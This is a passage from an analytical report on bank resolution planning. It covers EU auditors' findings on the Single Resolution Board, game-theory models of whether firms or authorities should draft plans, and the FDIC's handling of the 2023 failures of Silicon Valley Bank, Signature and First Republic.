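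The Board said it needed secrecy to protect financial stability, and this argument has some merit. If depositors learned that a bank could not be resolved, they might start the run that planners fear. But secrecy makes the authority's work hard to check. In the European Court of Auditors' *Contact Committee report on the Preparation for resolution*, the EU's public audit offices asked for unlimited access to any information they considered relevant to auditing bank resolution.

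The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/808* (2026), part of a reform of the EU's rules for failing banks, is meant to allow somewhat more openness. Its preamble says the Board should be able to disclose its own analyses, including its assessments of resolvability, but only if disclosure would not harm financial, monetary or economic policy and an overriding public interest justifies it, which is a demanding condition. In the United States, where banks write their own plans, regulators already publish their feedback letters and banks publish a summary of each plan, so outsiders can learn more about a plan there than in the EU.

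### What the auditors found in the first plans

The 2017 audit is the most detailed outside examination of how well a public authority wrote these plans. The auditors read 40 chapters about 31 banks, chosen at random from the 58 complete plans the Board had prepared by the end of January 2017, with at most two chapters from any one plan. The Board had first removed the data about individual banks, so the auditors could see what kind of analysis the chapters contained but could not judge whether any plan was complete or consistent.

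| What the plan should contain | What the auditors found in the sample |
|---|---|
| A timeframe for the main steps | None |
| An assessment of whether the strategy is feasible | None |
| The legal powers the Board intends to use | None |
| Alternatives to the preferred strategy | Missing from the vast majority of relevant chapters |
| A clear conclusion on whether the bank is resolvable | None |

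Most of the plans relied on the same strategy, a bail-in over a weekend, although some indicated that the bank's computers would have trouble delivering the data in time. They usually gave general reasons for ruling out ordinary insolvency, such as substantial adverse effects on the national banking sector. An internal review by the Board found that some teams had classified private banking or asset management as critical, while others had classified them as non-critical in similar circumstances.

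The Board replied that the plans were only part of its work. Its teams had first written detailed drafts of 150 to 300 pages, but in the second half of 2016 it told them to aim for about 40. It wanted plans that its members could compare and use to make decisions, with the supporting analysis kept elsewhere. The auditors checked this analysis for three banks and found that it filled some of the gaps in the plans, but important ones remained.

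The Board had a reasonable case for short plans, given Gould's complaint about the length of the American ones. But the missing timetable and fallback strategy would have fit easily into 40 pages, and officials would want both on the Friday evening when a bank fails. The Board has since developed templates for its plans, common guidance, and a tool for comparing how its teams identify critical functions.

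The plans were also late. The Board needed 130 plans, fewer than it had banks, because some banks belonged to the same group. By the end of January 2017 it had adopted 64 and prepared one more. For another 32 banks it had only an early version that mostly analysed the business, and for 33 it had nothing. Even the adopted plans lacked two compulsory parts, the binding MREL requirement and a decision on substantive impediments. The Board expected to have fully compliant plans for all its banks by 2020, five years after it began work. In June 2017, while the audit was still under way, it had to resolve Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank.

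A shortage of staff explains much of the delay. The European Commission had estimated, partly from a comparison with the FDIC, that the Board would need 309 people by the end of 2015. The Board had 101 by then and 171 a year later. Most of its planning team leaders were responsible for more than ten banks each. Even if the Board and the national authorities met their staffing plans for 2017, each bank would have the equivalent of two full-time planners. Few people had experience in bank resolution, and the Board was competing for them with the ECB, the Commission and the banks themselves. It recruited about 160 people during 2017 and expected to have 306 staff by early 2018.

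Judging from the Board's experience, a government that set up a new body to write takeover plans for AI developers would probably have the same difficulty, because it would be trying to hire the people those developers most want to employ.

The audit is weaker evidence about whether authorities in general write good plans, because the Board was only two years old and had started from nothing. The plans that American banks wrote for themselves were no better at a similar stage.

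The Board's early faults were not only those of a new organisation, because a second audit still found weaknesses once the Board was established. The audit began in April 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECA special report resolution planning in the SRM* (2021), and also covered the Board's oversight of national plans for smaller banks. The European Court of Auditors (2021) found progress, but some key elements were still missing. According to Maxwell's *EU bank resolution framework needs more work, bloc’s auditors find* (2021), the auditors criticised the Board for failing to address weaknesses in the quality, timeliness and consistency of its planning. More people were working on resolution by then, although the national authorities had slightly reduced their contribution.

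### Powers the Board was slow to use

The Board was especially slow to use its powers over impediments. Its 2016 plans identified only "potential" impediments, and the Board took no formal action on them because it had not declared them substantive. It intended to begin making formal findings in 2018 and expected the full process to take about a year. The European Court of Auditors thought this policy did not meet the legal requirements.

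The Board preferred to persuade banks, so it told them about the potential impediments and encouraged them to act. For instance, some banks had sold large volumes of bonds to ordinary savers, which would make a bail-in painful and politically difficult, so the Board encouraged them to sell fewer.

Critics were still raising the issue when the second audit came out. Giegold, then a German Green member of the European Parliament, complained that the Board had not put important powers into operation and that this undermined its credibility. Above all, he wanted it to "get a grip on the substantive impediments". Rimantas Šadžius, the member of the Court of Auditors who presented the report, more mildly asked the Board to identify obstacles in advance and try to remove them with the banks, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors identifies shortcomings in bank resolution planning*.

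The Board's caution is understandable. A formal finding would have tied up scarce staff for a year, invited an appeal and delayed the bank's plan. A leak might also have frightened the bank's creditors. These reasons are inferences from the rules and the Board's circumstances, but all would apply to a well-run authority too.

Persuasion seems to have achieved a lot. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, EU lawmakers say banks have made significant progress towards resolvability, particularly in building up their capacity to absorb losses. Progress on that capacity was the easiest to enforce, because the authority can set a number and check whether the bank meets it. It's harder to tell whether persuasion has worked as well on legal structures and computer systems. Wells Fargo fixed its plan within months after US regulators restricted it, but the Board had no comparable case in its early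 years.

The lawmakers also concede that authorities have seldom used the EU's resolution system. Countries have usually dealt with failing small and medium-sized banks under national rules, sometimes with taxpayers' money. One reason, the lawmakers say, is that public funding was easier to obtain outside resolution than within it. Better plans would not have solved that funding problem.

The reform adds a rule to the impediments procedure. When the Board accepts a remedy that a bank has proposed, it must issue a decision and instruct the national authorities to make the bank carry out the remedy. According to LexBlog's *CMDI legislation published in the OJ* (2026), most of the regulation applies from 11 May 2028. Changes that concern only the workings of the euro-area system apply from June 2026.

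### From writing plans to testing them

The early plans relied heavily on bail-in, but the Board did not require banks to test whether they could carry it out. The European Court of Auditors said that completing a bail-in within 48 hours would be an immense technical challenge for most banks. A bank has to work out exactly which of its debts the authority can convert, and its records may be spread over many systems. The auditors recommended that the Board make banks run tests by the end of 2018.

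The Board replied that a bail-in takes legal effect as soon as the authority orders it, so no creditor escapes losses if the paperwork takes longer. This is a fair answer about who bears the losses, but it is less reassuring for trading partners, who will want to know on Monday morning how much capital the bank has and who owns it.

The authorities had not practised enough either. Soon after it was set up, the Board ran several simulations of a bank failure with the ECB, the Commission and officials from Britain and the United States. The participants practised making the decisions but did not rehearse the whole resolution, and no national resolution authorities from the euro area took part. By mid-2017 the Board had not repeated the exercises, although its staff and computer systems had changed considerably.

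In 2020 the Board set out what banks should be able to do in a resolution and gave them until the end of 2023 to build most of those capabilities. Its strategy for 2024 to 2028 shifts effort from drafting plans to testing whether banks and authorities could carry them out.

The 2026 reform should help with this by making some planning lighter and letting the Single Resolution Board prepare earlier. It allows the Board to plan in less detail for a minor subsidiary if this does not make the group harder to resolve, and no longer requires it to adopt a plan for a bank that is already being wound up. When a bank gets into trouble, the Board will be able to look for buyers, update its information and prepare a valuation without waiting for the supervisor to intervene.

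Testing also involves the bank's managers in the plan, which better drafting can't do. If the authority writes the plan and shows the bank only a summary, the managers have little reason to think of it as theirs. Yet in a bail-in, the bank's staff would have to find the data over the weekend, keep the payment systems running and reopen the branches. The Board can point to the workshops, the self-assessments and the bank's right to propose remedies as ways of involving managers, but a rehearsal involves them more directly because they have to produce the data themselves. The authority can also see how long that takes.

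## How information and interest decide who should draft

A bank knows more about itself than its regulator does, but it would like a milder plan than the public would choose. The bank's draft would reflect both its knowledge and that preference. If the authority writes the plan instead, it can leave out the preference but loses some of the knowledge.

Economists' standard analysis of this trade-off goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studies an informed adviser and a decision maker who want somewhat different things. A simplified version shows when the firm should draft the plan and when the authority should.

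### A plan reduced to one number

Suppose a resolution plan is a single number, the degree of intervention, ranging from 0 (the authority leaves the firm alone) to 1 (it takes over everything). The right number depends on facts about the firm, and every value in that range is equally likely. The firm knows the right number but wants the plan to be lower than that by *b*. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the plan and the right number, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

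If the firm drafts and everyone follows its plan, the plan is always too low by *b* and the loss is *b*². If the authority drafts from its own estimate, it is right on average but its errors have variance *s*², so its average loss is *s*². The firm should therefore draft when its bias, *b*, is smaller than the authority's typical error, *s*.

For example, a firm with a bias of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.01 when it drafts the plan. An authority with a typical error of 0.2 would cause a loss of 0.04, so it should let the firm draft. An authority with a typical error of 0.05 would cause a loss of 0.0025, so it should draft the plan itself. An authority that knew nothing would always choose 0.5, and its typical error would be about 0.29. If the firm's bias is larger than that, even this authority should draft.

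### When the authority has only the firm's word

The authority could also ask the firm for the right number and then draft the plan itself. Suppose the authority has no information of its own and cannot check the answer, and the firm's bias is again 0.1. If the authority believed exact answers, a firm whose right number was 0.6 would say 0.5. Once the authority learned to add 0.1, the firm would say 0.4, and soon the authority could not rely on an exact answer.

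Crawford and Sobel showed that the firm can still convey which of a few ranges the number lies in, but nothing more precise. With a bias of 0.1, it can credibly say only whether the number is below or above 0.7. The authority then picks the middle of that range, 0.35 or 0.85. A firm whose right number is exactly 0.7 wants a plan of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which it gets. Firms with lower numbers prefer 0.35 and firms with higher numbers prefer 0.85, so none gains by lying. The lower range is wider because a firm that wants little intervention is less believable when it says it needs little.

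The average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss if the firm drafts. With a bias of 0.3, the firm would say "low" whatever the truth was, so its report carries no information. The authority then chooses 0.5 and loses about 0.083 on average, slightly less than the 0.09 it would lose by letting the firm draft.

The table adds three other values of *b*. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure a real bank's bias on such a scale. The calculation follows an example in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky 2024), except that the adviser in the notes wants a higher number and this firm wants a lower one.

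| Firm's bias (*b*) | What the firm can credibly say | Loss if the authority drafts on the firm's word | Loss if the firm drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.87, or above 0.87 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.7 or above 0.7 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.9 or above 0.9 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.27 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.09 |

In every row where the authority can learn anything from what the firm tells it, the authority would do better to let the firm draft. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that a decision maker should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the decision maker's uncertainty. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes an exception, in which a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The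 minister can sometimes do better this way than by delegating, because the senior official's filtering makes the junior's reports more believable.

Dessein's result holds only if the authority follows the firm's plan. If the authority intends to correct the plan for bias, the firm will expect this and write a milder one, and the authority will again learn only roughly what the firm knows. A Title I plan binds neither the bankruptcy court nor the FDIC, so it is formally closer to advice than to delegation. In practice, an authority with one weekend to act may not have time to write a better plan and may follow the bank's anyway.

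The firm and the authority must also have some interests in common. If a firm wants the same outcome whatever the facts, as an AI developer opposed to any takeover might, the authority cannot learn from the firm's statements alone how much to intervene, because the firm would say the same thing in every case.

A bank may still be believable about other questions. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer learns nothing from praise for both goods, but the seller can credibly say which is better, since it earns the same from either sale. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Likewise, a bank that would equally dislike losing either of two subsidiaries might say honestly which is easier to separate. But Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, because even a slight preference between the two could determine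 the answer.

### Records and forecasts

So far the authority has been unable to check anything the firm says, but much of a resolution plan consists of facts it can check. A bank can prove what a contract contains by showing it, and can prove that its computers can list every insured deposit within a day by producing the list in that time.

Grossman and Milgrom separately studied communication in 1981 in which a firm can withhold evidence but cannot lie. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts their approach with Crawford and Sobel's. When the firm can prove what it wants the authority to believe, withholding evidence stops working. Suppose each firm can prove its right number is no higher than it really is. A firm at 0.1 will do so, because otherwise the authority will assume it is average. Once the firms below the average have offered proof, the authority expects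 a higher number from those that stay silent, so a firm at 0.6, which benefited from being taken for average, now wants to prove its number too. This continues until only a firm that needs the maximum intervention gains nothing from offering proof.

Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, points out that the direction of the proof matters. Being able to prove the opposite, here that a firm needs at least a certain amount of intervention, would not have this effect, because the firm would rarely want to prove it.

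The authority also has to know what evidence the firm should have. It can treat a missing list of payment systems as a bad sign only if it knows the bank uses payment systems. Standard templates help because an empty box is easy to notice, but they do not help with a dependency nobody at the authority has thought of.

Forecasts are harder to check than records. No document can prove that trading partners will keep trading with a bank while it fails, and in 2014 American regulators found the banks' plans too optimistic in forecasts of this kind. The authority therefore has reason to trust what a bank can demonstrate and to treat its predictions as claims from an interested party.

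Penalties for false statements can make what a firm says more reliable. Sobel describes Kartik's version of the model, in which the penalty for a lie grows with its distance from the truth. Without any penalty, the authority and the firm can get stuck in a situation where the authority ignores everything the firm says, so the firm has no reason to say anything useful. Even a very small penalty rules this out when more informative communication is possible. At a bias of 0.3 it is not possible, so only a substantial penalty would help, and the authority would have to be able to prove the lie. Proving it is feasible for a false list of subsidiaries, but much harder for an optimistic forecast about a failure that may never happen.

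An authority that improves its own knowledge will make smaller errors, but it may learn less from the firm. Moreno de Barreda (2010) shows in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that an expert's advice can become less informative when the decision maker has its own information.

### What a veto adds

Under Title I, the bank drafts the plan and the regulators can reject it. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves a decision maker worse off than delegating completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A veto seems to combine the firm's knowledge with protection against its bias, but a firm that fears rejection may propose what the reviewer will pass instead of what it knows would work.

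A veto is also weak if rejecting the plan leaves the authority with nothing. Suppose the right degree of intervention is 0.5 and the firm has a bias of 0.3, so it proposes 0.2. If the authority rejects this and no other plan exists, the degree of intervention is 0. The loss is 0.09 with the firm's plan and 0.25 with none, so the authority accepts the plan even if it knows exactly how much the firm has understated the problem.

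*Accept or Reject* examines a reviewer who must approve or refuse a project on the recommendation of a biased agent. The agent recommends some bad projects along with enough good ones to make approval worthwhile, and the reviewer approves more bad projects as the bias grows. A reviewer with no information of its own gets the same outcome as if it had let the agent decide.

A reviewer therefore needs independent information and the power to impose consequences on a firm whose plan it rejects. American regulators had some of both when they made Citigroup rework its derivatives wind-down under new conditions and when they restricted Wells Fargo in 2016.

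### Rules that make firms plan

In these models the firm already knows the right number. A real bank has to find out which of its companies depend on each other, which takes money and staff time it may prefer to spend on something else.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules that require firms to write their own plans. A regulator's usual alternatives are to prescribe equipment or methods, which works well if firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, or to set a result and measure whether firms achieve it. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for making each firm write its own plan under general criteria if firms vary a lot and the result is hard to measure.

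American food processors, for instance, must identify the points in production where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set a limit for each point and record whether they stay within it. The regulator could not write a suitable plan for every plant, and laboratory results may arrive after perishable food has left. Large banks meet the same two conditions, because they differ greatly from one another and nobody can observe whether a bank fails in an orderly way until it fails.

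Requiring firms to plan can be useful even if they don't have to carry out the plan. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals plan how to use less but does not require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The firms reported this themselves, and the projects they carried out were probably the ones that saved them money.

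But if the regulator will force a firm to act on what it discovers, the firm has a reason not to look. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm with a 10% chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 to the firm, which will plan voluntarily if the work costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000. A firm that has to plan anyway can leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to spot, and these may be the ones for which the regulator needed the firm's expertise.

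Bank managers have even less to gain from a resolution plan than a food company has from a safety plan. A safety plan helps the company avoid losing customers over contaminated food, whereas a resolution plan describes what happens after the managers have lost control. Coglianese and Lazer would expect a regulator in this position to have to enforce both the planning and any changes that follow from it. They consider this the most demanding case and probably the most common.

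The results in food safety were mixed. Three years after fish processors had to start planning, most of their plans still did not comply with the rules. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese also cautions that planning requirements do not always change firms' performance much.

### Fantasy documents

An organisation may also write a plan mainly to reassure people. The sociologist Clarke (1999) calls such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable*, his study of plans for rebuilding society after nuclear war, evacuating people after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up large oil spills. Nobody had enough experience of these disasters to know whether the plans would work, and the plans promised far more than anyone could deliver.

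Clarke describes how he came to the idea in University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. After the Exxon tanker spill of 1989, he went to Valdez, the Alaskan town where the oil pipeline ends. It had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, and it claimed that it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. One set of figures accounted for 4,000 barrels of spilled oil:

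| What would happen to the oil | Barrels |
|---|---|
| Lost to weathering and evaporation | 400 |
| Collected by skimmers | 1,000 |
| Dispersed | 1,000 |
| Recovered from the shore | 1,500 |
| Not recovered | 100 |

Clarke would count recovering 20% of the oil as a success, and says no response to an open-water spill had ever recovered that much. The planners took assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to a large spill with few changes. Each line of the plan looked precise, so a reader checking the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

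Clarke wrote his essay in 2010, while oil was still flowing from BP's blown-out well in the Gulf of Mexico. He thought it highly likely that BP had made the same mistake in its spill planning, by assuming that shallow-water methods would work in deep water. If so, BP had never properly tested the blowout preventer (the device meant to seal the well) at that depth or modelled anything close to the worst case. Clarke was inferring this from the Alaska case, and he acknowledged that he did not yet have the details.

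Other parts of his argument rest on firmer evidence. In 1979, a blowout in the same gulf released oil for nearly ten months, and the blowout preventer failed then too, so BP's planners had an earlier disaster to study. They also worked for a company under pressure to drill quickly. The rig cost nearly $1 million a day and was overdue at another site. Before BP's blowout, a company official overruled objections to a risky procedure.

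Clarke also blames the government. Officials in Alaska and the Gulf approved the companies' plans without requiring realistic tests of safety equipment, and they were as willing as the companies to overpromise. In his account, government agencies write fantasy documents of their own, with a similar incentive. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, describes organisations planning unrealistically to reassure the groups they answer to. An authority answers to legislators and the public, who also want to hear that it can handle a crisis.

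### When the authority has its own bias

In the first version of the model, the authority was ignorant but impartial. If it also leans away from the right number by an amount *d*, its average loss is *s*² + *d*². An impartial authority with a typical error of 0.08 should draft in place of a firm with a bias of 0.1, because the authority's loss is 0.0064 and the firm's is 0.01. If the authority also has a bias of 0.1, its loss rises to 0.0164 and the firm should draft.

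Capture, in which officials come to favour the firms they oversee, has the worst effect. A fully captured authority has the same bias as the firm and still makes its own errors, so its plan is worse on average than one the firm would have written. Coglianese and Lazer think capture is more likely when the criteria for a good plan are vague, because inspectors can then interpret them in the firm's favour. Resolution planning uses words like "credible" and "feasible", which are open to wide interpretation. A captured authority's plan can also mislead people who would have been suspicious of one written by the bank.

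Lack of skill makes *s* larger. The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversees, so it has far more access than most regulators do. Yet government auditors found in 2002 that these inspectors could judge whether a plant was following its plan but lacked the expertise in microbial contamination to judge whether the plan was any good. A planning authority likewise can make only limited use of a bank's data without people who understand the business, and the Single Resolution Board had few of them in its early years.

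A shortage of qualified staff also causes delay. Officials at the department's two largest inspection offices said they could need up to five more years to review all the plans they were responsible for. Coglianese and Lazer saw two bad outcomes: firms would either be stuck with old plans until the regulator could look at new ones, or operate for years under plans that nobody had reviewed. An authority that writes the plans itself faces a similar problem, because the firm can change faster than the authority can redraft. The authority's estimate gets worse with each reorganisation it hasn't yet taken into account.

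Officials may also delay to avoid the consequences of acting. If an authority declares that a bank has a serious obstacle to resolution, it immediately faces an argument with the bank, while the problems caused by waiting may fall on a later official or never arise. This is a plausible inference from officials' incentives, and it fits the Single Resolution Board's reluctance to make formal findings, though the Board also had practical reasons to go slowly.

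An official who wants to avoid blame may plan for far more intervention than is necessary, for fear of leaving something out, or may avoid committing to anything, so that nobody can later show that the plan was wrong. The Court of Auditors found no timetable in the early European plans and no clear conclusion on whether a bank was resolvable. This vagueness looks like an attempt to avoid blame, but inexperience and a shortage of staff would have produced much the same plans.

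These faults are harder to correct because the authority usually has no reviewer with the powers a regulator has over a bank. When a bank writes a weak plan, a willing regulator can test it and impose restrictions. When the Single Resolution Board wrote weak plans, the auditors could publish criticism and recommend changes but could not order the Board to write better ones.

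## What happened to the plans when banks failed

Between 2017 and 2023, authorities in the United States and Europe dealt with seven large or internationally active banks that had failed or were about to. In at least four cases, they set aside the strategy they had expected to use. A strategy here is the choice of what to do with the bank, such as selling it or converting its debt into shares. The authorities got more use out of their preparations (records, contacts, legal documents and trained staff), which help under almost any strategy.

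| Bank | Who was responsible for a plan | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Banco Popular (June 2017) | Single Resolution Board | Sold it to Santander |
| Sberbank Europe (March 2022) | Single Resolution Board | Sold two subsidiaries and left the parent to be wound up |
| Silicon Valley Bank (March 2023) | The bank, with separate FDIC documents | Ran it as a bridge bank, then sold it to First Citizens |
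| Signature (March 2023) | The bank, with separate FDIC documents | Ran it as a bridge bank, then sold nearly all its deposits and some of its loans to Flagstar |
| Silicon Valley Bank UK (March 2023) | Bank of England | Sold it to HSBC |
| Credit Suisse (March 2023) | FINMA, the Swiss regulator | Arranged a takeover by UBS |
| First Republic (May 2023) | The bank, with separate FDIC documents | Sold it to JPMorgan Chase |

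In every case, another bank ended up with all or part of the business, whatever the plan had prescribed.

### What the American banks had filed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had put more than half of its assets into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In early March 2023 it sold bonds at a loss and tried to raise capital, and its depositors panicked. Almost all of their money was above the insurance limit. They withdrew $42 billion in one day, according to Hill (2023), in *Remarks by Vice Chairman Travis Hill at the Bipartisan Policy Center*. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $2.8 billion in deposits on its worst day, in 2008. On the morning of Thursday 9 March most people still thought SVB would survive, but California's regulator closed it the next day. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank that Sunday. First Republic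 lost deposits in the same panic but stayed open until 1 May.

All three banks were large enough to need an IDI plan. SVB filed its first plan in December 2022, and First Republic filed its third. Signature's first was not due until June 2023, three months after it failed. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) attributes the late filings to the FDIC. The agency stopped collecting these plans in November 2018 while it reconsidered its rule, and did not resume until January 2021. Without that pause, SVB and First Republic would probably have filed in 2019 and Signature in 2021.

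The FDIC takes about four months to review a plan for the first time. It had not finished reviewing either of the December plans when the failures began, so neither bank had received any comments.

The public section of Silicon Valley Bank's *2022 Covered Insured Depository Institution Resolution Plan* (2022) lists several options for the FDIC, including selling the whole bank to one buyer or selling it in parts. The bank's managers thought these would allow an orderly resolution that preserved the bank's value. Most of the plan's figures are from the end of 2021, when the bank had $191 billion in deposits and $13.7 billion in cash. The unused credit lines listed in the plan add up to another $14.7 billion, but only $0.8 billion of that was at the Federal Reserve's discount window, where banks can borrow at short notice. The bank also owned $126 billion of securities, but it could not turn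 them into cash in an afternoon unless it had already arranged to borrow against them.

FDIC officials later complained that SVB had left out information they needed, including possible buyers for the whole bank or its parts, how it would communicate in a crisis, and how much cash it would need. An official in the division responsible for large banks said the plan's poor quality made it harder to understand how the bank was connected to its parent company.

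First Republic's managers had more practice and a simpler bank to describe, with no foreign offices and nearly all of its business in one legal entity. First Republic Bank's *CIDI Resolution Plan* (2022) called deposits a relatively stable source of funding and said the FDIC could resolve the bank without extraordinary government support. The claim about deposits proved wrong within months. The claim about government support held up in a narrow sense, because the government did not use its emergency powers to protect First Republic's uninsured depositors. But the bank had borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve before it closed, and the FDIC took over the debt.

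Gould's complaint that SVB did not follow its plan is only partly fair. A single buyer eventually took most of the bank, which was one of the options its managers had given. But those options were broad enough to cover most ways of selling a bank, and the FDIC still had to work out who might buy it and on what terms.

### The FDIC's own plans

The FDIC also did its own planning for these banks, so the American failures provide some evidence about plans written by an authority. It had a general framework for resolving any large regional bank and separate documents assessing how it might resolve each one.

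The individual documents were out of date. The FDIC had not had time to add what it learned from the December 2022 filings. It was also moving to a new format that rated each bank on matters such as its complexity and the strategies for resolving it. It had tried this format on Signature but not yet on SVB or First Republic. Another document, meant to coordinate staff during a resolution, had been a prototype for two years.

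In November 2022, FDIC staff held an exercise on Signature Bank in which they discussed three questions but did not simulate a failure. They concluded that the agency would probably have to liquidate the bank, given its business and its many uninsured deposits. When Signature failed four months later, the FDIC instead kept it open as a bridge bank and sold nearly all its deposits and some of its loans to another bank.

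The general framework was a draft from August 2022. It divided a resolution into 14 areas of work and 63 main actions, and marked 35 gaps as high priority. For example, it did not yet have a method for estimating the value of selling a bank through a bridge bank, although the FDIC normally has to compare the costs of its options before choosing one. It also listed steps for letting bidders inspect a failed bank as still to be written, but did not mention that another FDIC division already had guidance on this.

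In 2019 the FDIC created a division for complex banks, which leads the resolution of any bank with at least $100 billion in assets. That division relies heavily on the older receiverships division, whose staff have closed many smaller banks. The receiverships staff generally did not know the new framework, so in 2023 they used their own procedures. They also had not seen the FDIC's assessments of individual banks. They received SVB's own plan on 9 March, one day before the bank failed and about three months after the FDIC received it.

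The two divisions had written memos dividing up their responsibilities but had not recently tested them together. During the resolutions they sometimes duplicated each other's work or sent separate requests for data to the failed banks' employees. Some staff did not know who was the executive lead, the official supposed to direct the strategy. Officials who had to join the boards of the bridge banks said they would have benefited from training. An online course for that role had existed since 2018, but the FDIC had not told its own officials to take it because it had expected to hire outsiders as directors.

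Many of these problems resulted from a shortage of staff. In February 2023, 28 of the 97 positions in the branch responsible for resolving large banks were vacant. Its planning team had to cover 25 insured banks, the eight largest American groups and three other firms, and also review the plans that banks submitted. It asked for 16 more permanent staff and got approval for 11.

The FDIC Office of Inspector General made 11 recommendations, and only one asked the agency to rewrite its plans for individual banks. Most of the others concerned staffing, training, joint exercises and cooperation between divisions. The FDIC accepted all 11 and expected to finish the work by June 2026. But the offices responsible for resolutions and for complex banks each lost roughly 20% of their staff in 2025, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*, which cites a later Inspector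 General report.

The evaluation is strong evidence that the FDIC was disorganised, but weaker evidence about the effects, because the evaluators compared the agency with its own standards for crisis readiness and did not estimate how much time or money better planning would have saved. The FDIC replied that its existing framework and staff had allowed it to act quickly and resolve the banks effectively. Both accounts can be true, because experienced staff can make up for a poor plan by working through the night, as many did.

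### Months of warning, then days

Before 2023, the FDIC drew up a typical timeline for the failure of a large regional bank. The FDIC would first put the bank on a watch list and update its planning documents. As the bank's condition worsened, officials would monitor it more closely, agree on who would do what, and start preparing to sell it. In the last 90 days before the failure, which the FDIC calls the runway, they would prepare the legal documents for a bridge bank and compare the costs of their options.

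| | Time on watch or under closer monitoring | Final stage before failure |
|---|---|---|
| FDIC's typical timeline | 450 days | 90 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 323 days | 1 day |
| Signature | 345 days | 2 days |
| First Republic | 48 days | 4 days |

The FDIC had been watching SVB and Signature for almost a year, but both banks went straight from the watch list to the final stage, skipping the middle stage of closer monitoring. The FDIC had left much of its practical preparation for that middle stage, including deciding how its two divisions would split their roles.

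In November 2022 a senior official in the complex-bank division told an FDIC advisory committee that a large regional bank would probably fail by running out of cash, and that it would happen quickly. The division's documents on SVB and Signature also mentioned that there might be little time to prepare before a failure. But the FDIC had not changed its general framework to reflect this risk, and its planners still scheduled essential work for a stage that a fast run would skip.

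The FDIC had more time with First Republic. On 12 March its board authorised officials to act on the potential closing of both Signature and First Republic (board minutes, FDIC 2023). The FDIC began looking for buyers on 27 April and sold the bank to JPMorgan on the day it closed, without a bridge bank. It also had more useful plans for First Republic. The bank had written two earlier versions of its plan, some of the receiverships staff had seen the latest one, and those staff had time to prepare a resolution plan of their own.

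First Republic's quicker sale is weak evidence for planning, because the bank was also easier to resolve in other ways. Its legal structure was simple, the FDIC was already its main federal supervisor, and everyone had seven weeks' notice because of the panic. Any of these might explain the quicker sale.

### Why the bridge banks lost value

When SVB failed on a Friday, the FDIC moved only the insured deposits to a new temporary bank. Uninsured depositors, who held most of the money, didn't know when they would get it back. By Sunday evening the government had decided to protect all depositors.

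The FDIC normally has to choose the resolution that costs its insurance fund the least. The Treasury Secretary can lift that restriction if a failure threatens the financial system, after consulting the President and receiving recommendations from two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's. This systemic risk exception allowed the FDIC to protect uninsured as well as insured deposits at SVB and Signature, as GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) explains. The FDIC could then move all of each bank's deposits into a bridge bank.

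Customers kept leaving SVB even after their deposits were guaranteed. Hill said a month later that the bank's value had fallen rapidly once the bridge bank opened on Monday, as depositors withdrew their money and moved their business elsewhere. A technology company with a guaranteed deposit still did not know who would own its bank the next month or whether the new owner would renew its loan. That uncertainty may explain why customers left, although Hill did not examine their reasons.

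The FDIC found a buyer for Signature's deposits after eight days and one for SVB after 16. Hill said one obstacle to selling SVB quickly was the time it took to set up a useful virtual data room. Bidders needed to examine the loans and deposits before they could name a price, and the deposits were shrinking while they waited. A bidder without good information will also offer less, to cover the risk of unpleasant surprises, and the FDIC's insurance fund absorbs the difference.

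Some of the delay came from the FDIC's own tools. Hill said in 2025 that staff had often needed days to compare bids because their computer model was outdated and they had to enter much of the data by hand. The FDIC has since replaced the model with one that takes hours. A complete data room would have saved less time with the old model, because the agency would still have been slow to identify the best offer.

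The FDIC also had to find cash to replace the deposits that left. The bridge banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, as First Republic had before it failed, and the FDIC took over $273 billion of this debt. It paid an interest penalty of one percentage point, which cost the insurance fund about $1 billion, and took nearly nine months to repay the debt. It raised some of the money more cheaply by packaging assets for sale to a government lender, but did not complete the first of these deals until six months after SVB failed. A bank could not have arranged any of this in its own plan, because only the FDIC could negotiate its own funding after taking over.

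SVB and Signature lost deposits quickly, which supports Hill's preference for a weekend sale, but the two cases don't show how much of the loss the bridge banks caused. The runs had started before the FDIC took over, and customers might have left a new owner too. A weekend sale would also have needed a suitable buyer by Sunday night, but the FDIC had one or two days' notice and SVB's data were not ready to inspect.

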